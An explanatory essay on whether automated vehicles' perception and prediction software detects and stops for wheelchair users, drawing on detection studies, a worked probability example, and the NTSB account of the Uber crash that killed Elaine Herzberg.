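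The evidence on detection is fairly encouraging. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detection models on video of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. All seven scored higher on people propelling their own wheelchairs than on pedestrians without aids. The best model overall scored 72.2 per cent for these wheelchair users and 44.1 per cent for pedestrians without aids, on a measure of how well a model finds people, classifies them and draws a tight box around them. It scored only 8.8 per cent for cane users, probably because canes are so thin that the models classified their users as pedestrians without aids.

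The test was easy in some respects. Graduate students played the wheelchair users, using only three wheelchairs in total, and Liu and colleagues recorded all the video on one day in the same car park. They mounted their camera on a four-metre pole, higher than a car's camera would be. They also did not compare the models with versions not trained on mobility aids, so the scores do not show how much the extra data helped. Still, the scores make it hard to argue that wheelchair users are inherently difficult to detect.

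A data set can include too few of the people it was built to help. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) collected 11,196 heat-camera images at an intersection so that traffic lights could give people with walking impairments up to six more seconds to cross. But pedestrians without mobility restrictions far outnumber the others in the images, and the researchers warn that models may not learn enough about the rarer groups.

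Developers can also target only the failures they know about. In the study that the term "outlier bias" comes from, Deitz used two models to classify curb ramps, the short slopes between sidewalk and road, in nine urban areas of the United States. The better model was 88 per cent accurate overall, but its accuracy varied between places, partly in ways that Deitz could not predict. Deitz did not test vehicles or wheelchair users. But if models of road users make similarly unpredictable errors, developers may not know which recordings they need until something goes wrong. Deitz recommends that people examine such errors one at a time and describe them in detail, which is slow and subjective. Treviranus's test with one friend was much the same kind of exercise.

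### Watching how the person moves

A car can watch the person in front of it instead of relying on what wheelchair users usually do. The type of mobility aid can be a poor guide to what an individual will do. *Passable for Whom?*, a November 2026 study of sidewalk barriers, surveyed 135 people about whether they could get past obstacles shown in photographs. At least 80 per cent of users agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of a photograph and a type of aid. The study proposes adjusting predictions to each person from a few examples, and the nearest equivalent for a car at an intersection is a few frames of video.

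Another invented example shows how much those frames could help. Suppose that each frame of backward motion is ten times as likely if the person really is travelling backwards as if she is travelling forwards, and that the frames are independent. A model that starts with a probability of 0.9 for "forward" gives odds of 1 to 9 for "backward". Each frame multiplies those odds by ten, so they become 10 to 9 after one frame and 100 to 9 after two, a probability of about 92 per cent. The other rows start from the higher confidence that more forward-only data produced in the earlier calculation.

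| Starting confidence in "forward" | "Backward" after 1 frame | After 2 frames | After 3 frames | After 4 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

With each tenfold increase in forward-only data, the model needs one more frame to correct its prediction. At 15 frames a second, the two-frame difference between the top and bottom rows is about an eighth of a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels just under two metres in that time. That could matter in an emergency, but the extra data only delays the correction. Under the earlier 5 per cent rule, even the most confident model would make the car wait after two frames.

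Real frames are not independent. If a shadow or a sudden swerve misleads the software in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so several frames may provide little more evidence than one. The correction fails completely if the model ignores observed motion, because the odds then never change, or if the software treats backward travel as impossible, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. If Treviranus's capture was a still image, the models in her test had no motion to learn from.

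*ROSA* (2026), a study of traffic at roundabouts, measured how much motion information improves forecasts of where road users will go. A model given only the position and type of each road user had an average error of 5.08 metres over a five-second forecast. Adding information about how the road users were moving cut this to 1.29 metres, but the error at the end of the five seconds was still 2.99 metres, nearly the width of a traffic lane. These results are for ordinary roundabout traffic, and a wheelchair user on an erratic path would probably be harder to predict.

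To use someone's past movement, the software must also recognize her as the same person from frame to frame. Liu and colleagues combined their better detection models with three tracking programs. The most accurate combination produced 451 tracks on a test video that contained 35, and the best produced 34 on another that contained 17. Some of the extra tracks may come from false detections. But whenever the software loses someone and starts a new track, it may lose the earlier frames that showed which way she was going.

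### The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an automated test car repeatedly discarded its record of a pedestrian's past movements in the seconds before it killed her. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour.

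The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later classified her as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Although she was walking across both lanes, it sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes assumed that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would.

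The software placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show.

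Herzberg's case is the closest independent parallel to Treviranus's explanation of her test. Uber's software detected an object, labelled it and predicted the movement typical of that label, although the object was moving differently. But the software was designed to assign typical goals to each class of object, whereas Treviranus thinks the models in her test learned their expectation from data. Uber's software also got the label wrong, while by Treviranus's account the models correctly identified a wheelchair.

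A lack of ordinary driving data does not explain the failure well. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and several of its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, but the designers had not allowed for such people. If the software discards a pedestrian's earlier positions, adding another thousand recordings of people crossing the road will not make it keep them.

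After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Uber was testing its own product, and six months of other improvements may have contributed to the result. Those might include better training data, especially for classification, but the changes to path prediction that the NTSB describes were made to the design.

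Whittaker and colleagues drew a different lesson in their 2019 report for the AI Now Institute. They asked whether the bicycle had caused the misclassification, and whether the software would also misclassify people on scooters or in wheelchairs. They argued that a system trained without such people would probably not recognise them as pedestrians. The worry was reasonable, but they did not test it. The report is also not fully independent support for Treviranus's account, because she made edits to it.

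Later writers have treated the worry as a finding. In *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026) cite the AI Now report for the statement that studies have shown that vehicles often struggle to recognise wheelchair users. Their own experiment tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people, who paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other groups. It measured human attention, so it cannot show what a car's software detects.

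Whittaker and colleagues also doubt that adding categories to a data set would be enough, because disability takes so many forms, changes over time and is often invisible. This objection is weaker at an intersection than in hiring or medicine, because a car can detect that someone is getting closer to its lane without identifying whether they are disabled or what they are sitting in.

### Stopping when the software is unsure

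A confidence score can be a poor warning that an image is out of distribution. A typical classification model scores each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. With two possible answers and scores of 6 and 1, the standard conversion gives the first answer a probability of 99.3 per cent. The conversion doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data, so a strange image that happens to produce two widely separated scores will still get a confident answer.

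Confidence scores can still be useful. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell manual from powered wheelchairs. They wanted to help automated vehicles prepare for passengers to board, and did not study street crossings. The best model classified 92.1 per cent of 194 test images correctly. When the researchers let it defer on the 30 per cent of images with the lowest confidence scores, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0 per cent.

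In round numbers, the model made 15 mistakes, and deferring on 58 images removed 12 of them. Deferral could not catch the other three because the model was confident in those answers. Treviranus's retest would be a worrying example of such confident mistakes, because the added training apparently made the models less likely to defer.

A planner can avoid depending on confidence by stopping for anyone near the car's path, whatever the forecast. Such a car would wait for Treviranus's friend even if its software predicted that she would return to the kerb. It would also wait for many people who didn't intend to cross, and unnecessary stops annoy passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Uber added its one-second delay to avoid needless braking. It later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile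 loop.

Simpler technology might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement for the NTSB, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Treviranus's friend does not move like that, so the result may not apply to her.

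### Whether developers have addressed the problem

In August 2026, Treviranus said that developers still had not addressed the problem she found. Uber's redesign is some evidence against such a broad claim. Software that remembers where someone has been should cope better with a person who travels backwards, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. But the simulation replayed a woman walking with a bicycle, and the studies of wheelchair users described above do not test whether a car would stop for one.

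No known public test has put an automated vehicle in front of a wheelchair moving backwards. A company could have run one privately, and its cars might pass. Treviranus's statement is therefore plausible but unproven, and settling it would require evidence from the companies' own testing.

Liu and colleagues point out that the labels in widely used public driving data sets, including the Waymo Open Dataset, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who do not. Outside researchers therefore cannot use those labels to check how a model performs for wheelchair users, let alone for the few who travel backwards. Waymo may have more detailed labels for its own use.

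Disability organisations are still asking for basic research. DREDF's *Comments on research ideas to support nationwide automated vehicle deployment* calls for immediate study of how disabled pedestrians interact with these vehicles. Paralyzed Veterans of America (PVA) told the US Department of Transportation that research must include detection and response testing "specifically for non-ambulatory pedestrians". Tests limited to crosswalks would miss wheelchair users travelling in the road, which PVA noted they often have to do where there is no usable sidewalk.

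In a slide in *When We Say "Safe Vehicles"* (2025), Carol Tyson, who handles government affairs for DREDF, asks whether a vehicle will stop for "a seated pedestrian moving backwards" or speed up. Five months later, in *A wheelchair user crossed the street* (2025), Tyson told the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, that there had been "modeling and anecdotes" of vehicles speeding up when they met a wheelchair user, but gave no source. The modelling may well be Treviranus's test, although she reported a decision to proceed and did not mention acceleration.

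Human drivers do not set a high standard for the safety of wheelchair users. Wheelchair users in the United States had a 36 per cent higher pedestrian death rate than the general population, according to a 2015 estimate cited in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers* (Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues, 2026). Almost half of the fatal crashes happened at intersections. Automated cars could reduce deaths among wheelchair users as a group and still fail to stop for one who crosses backwards.
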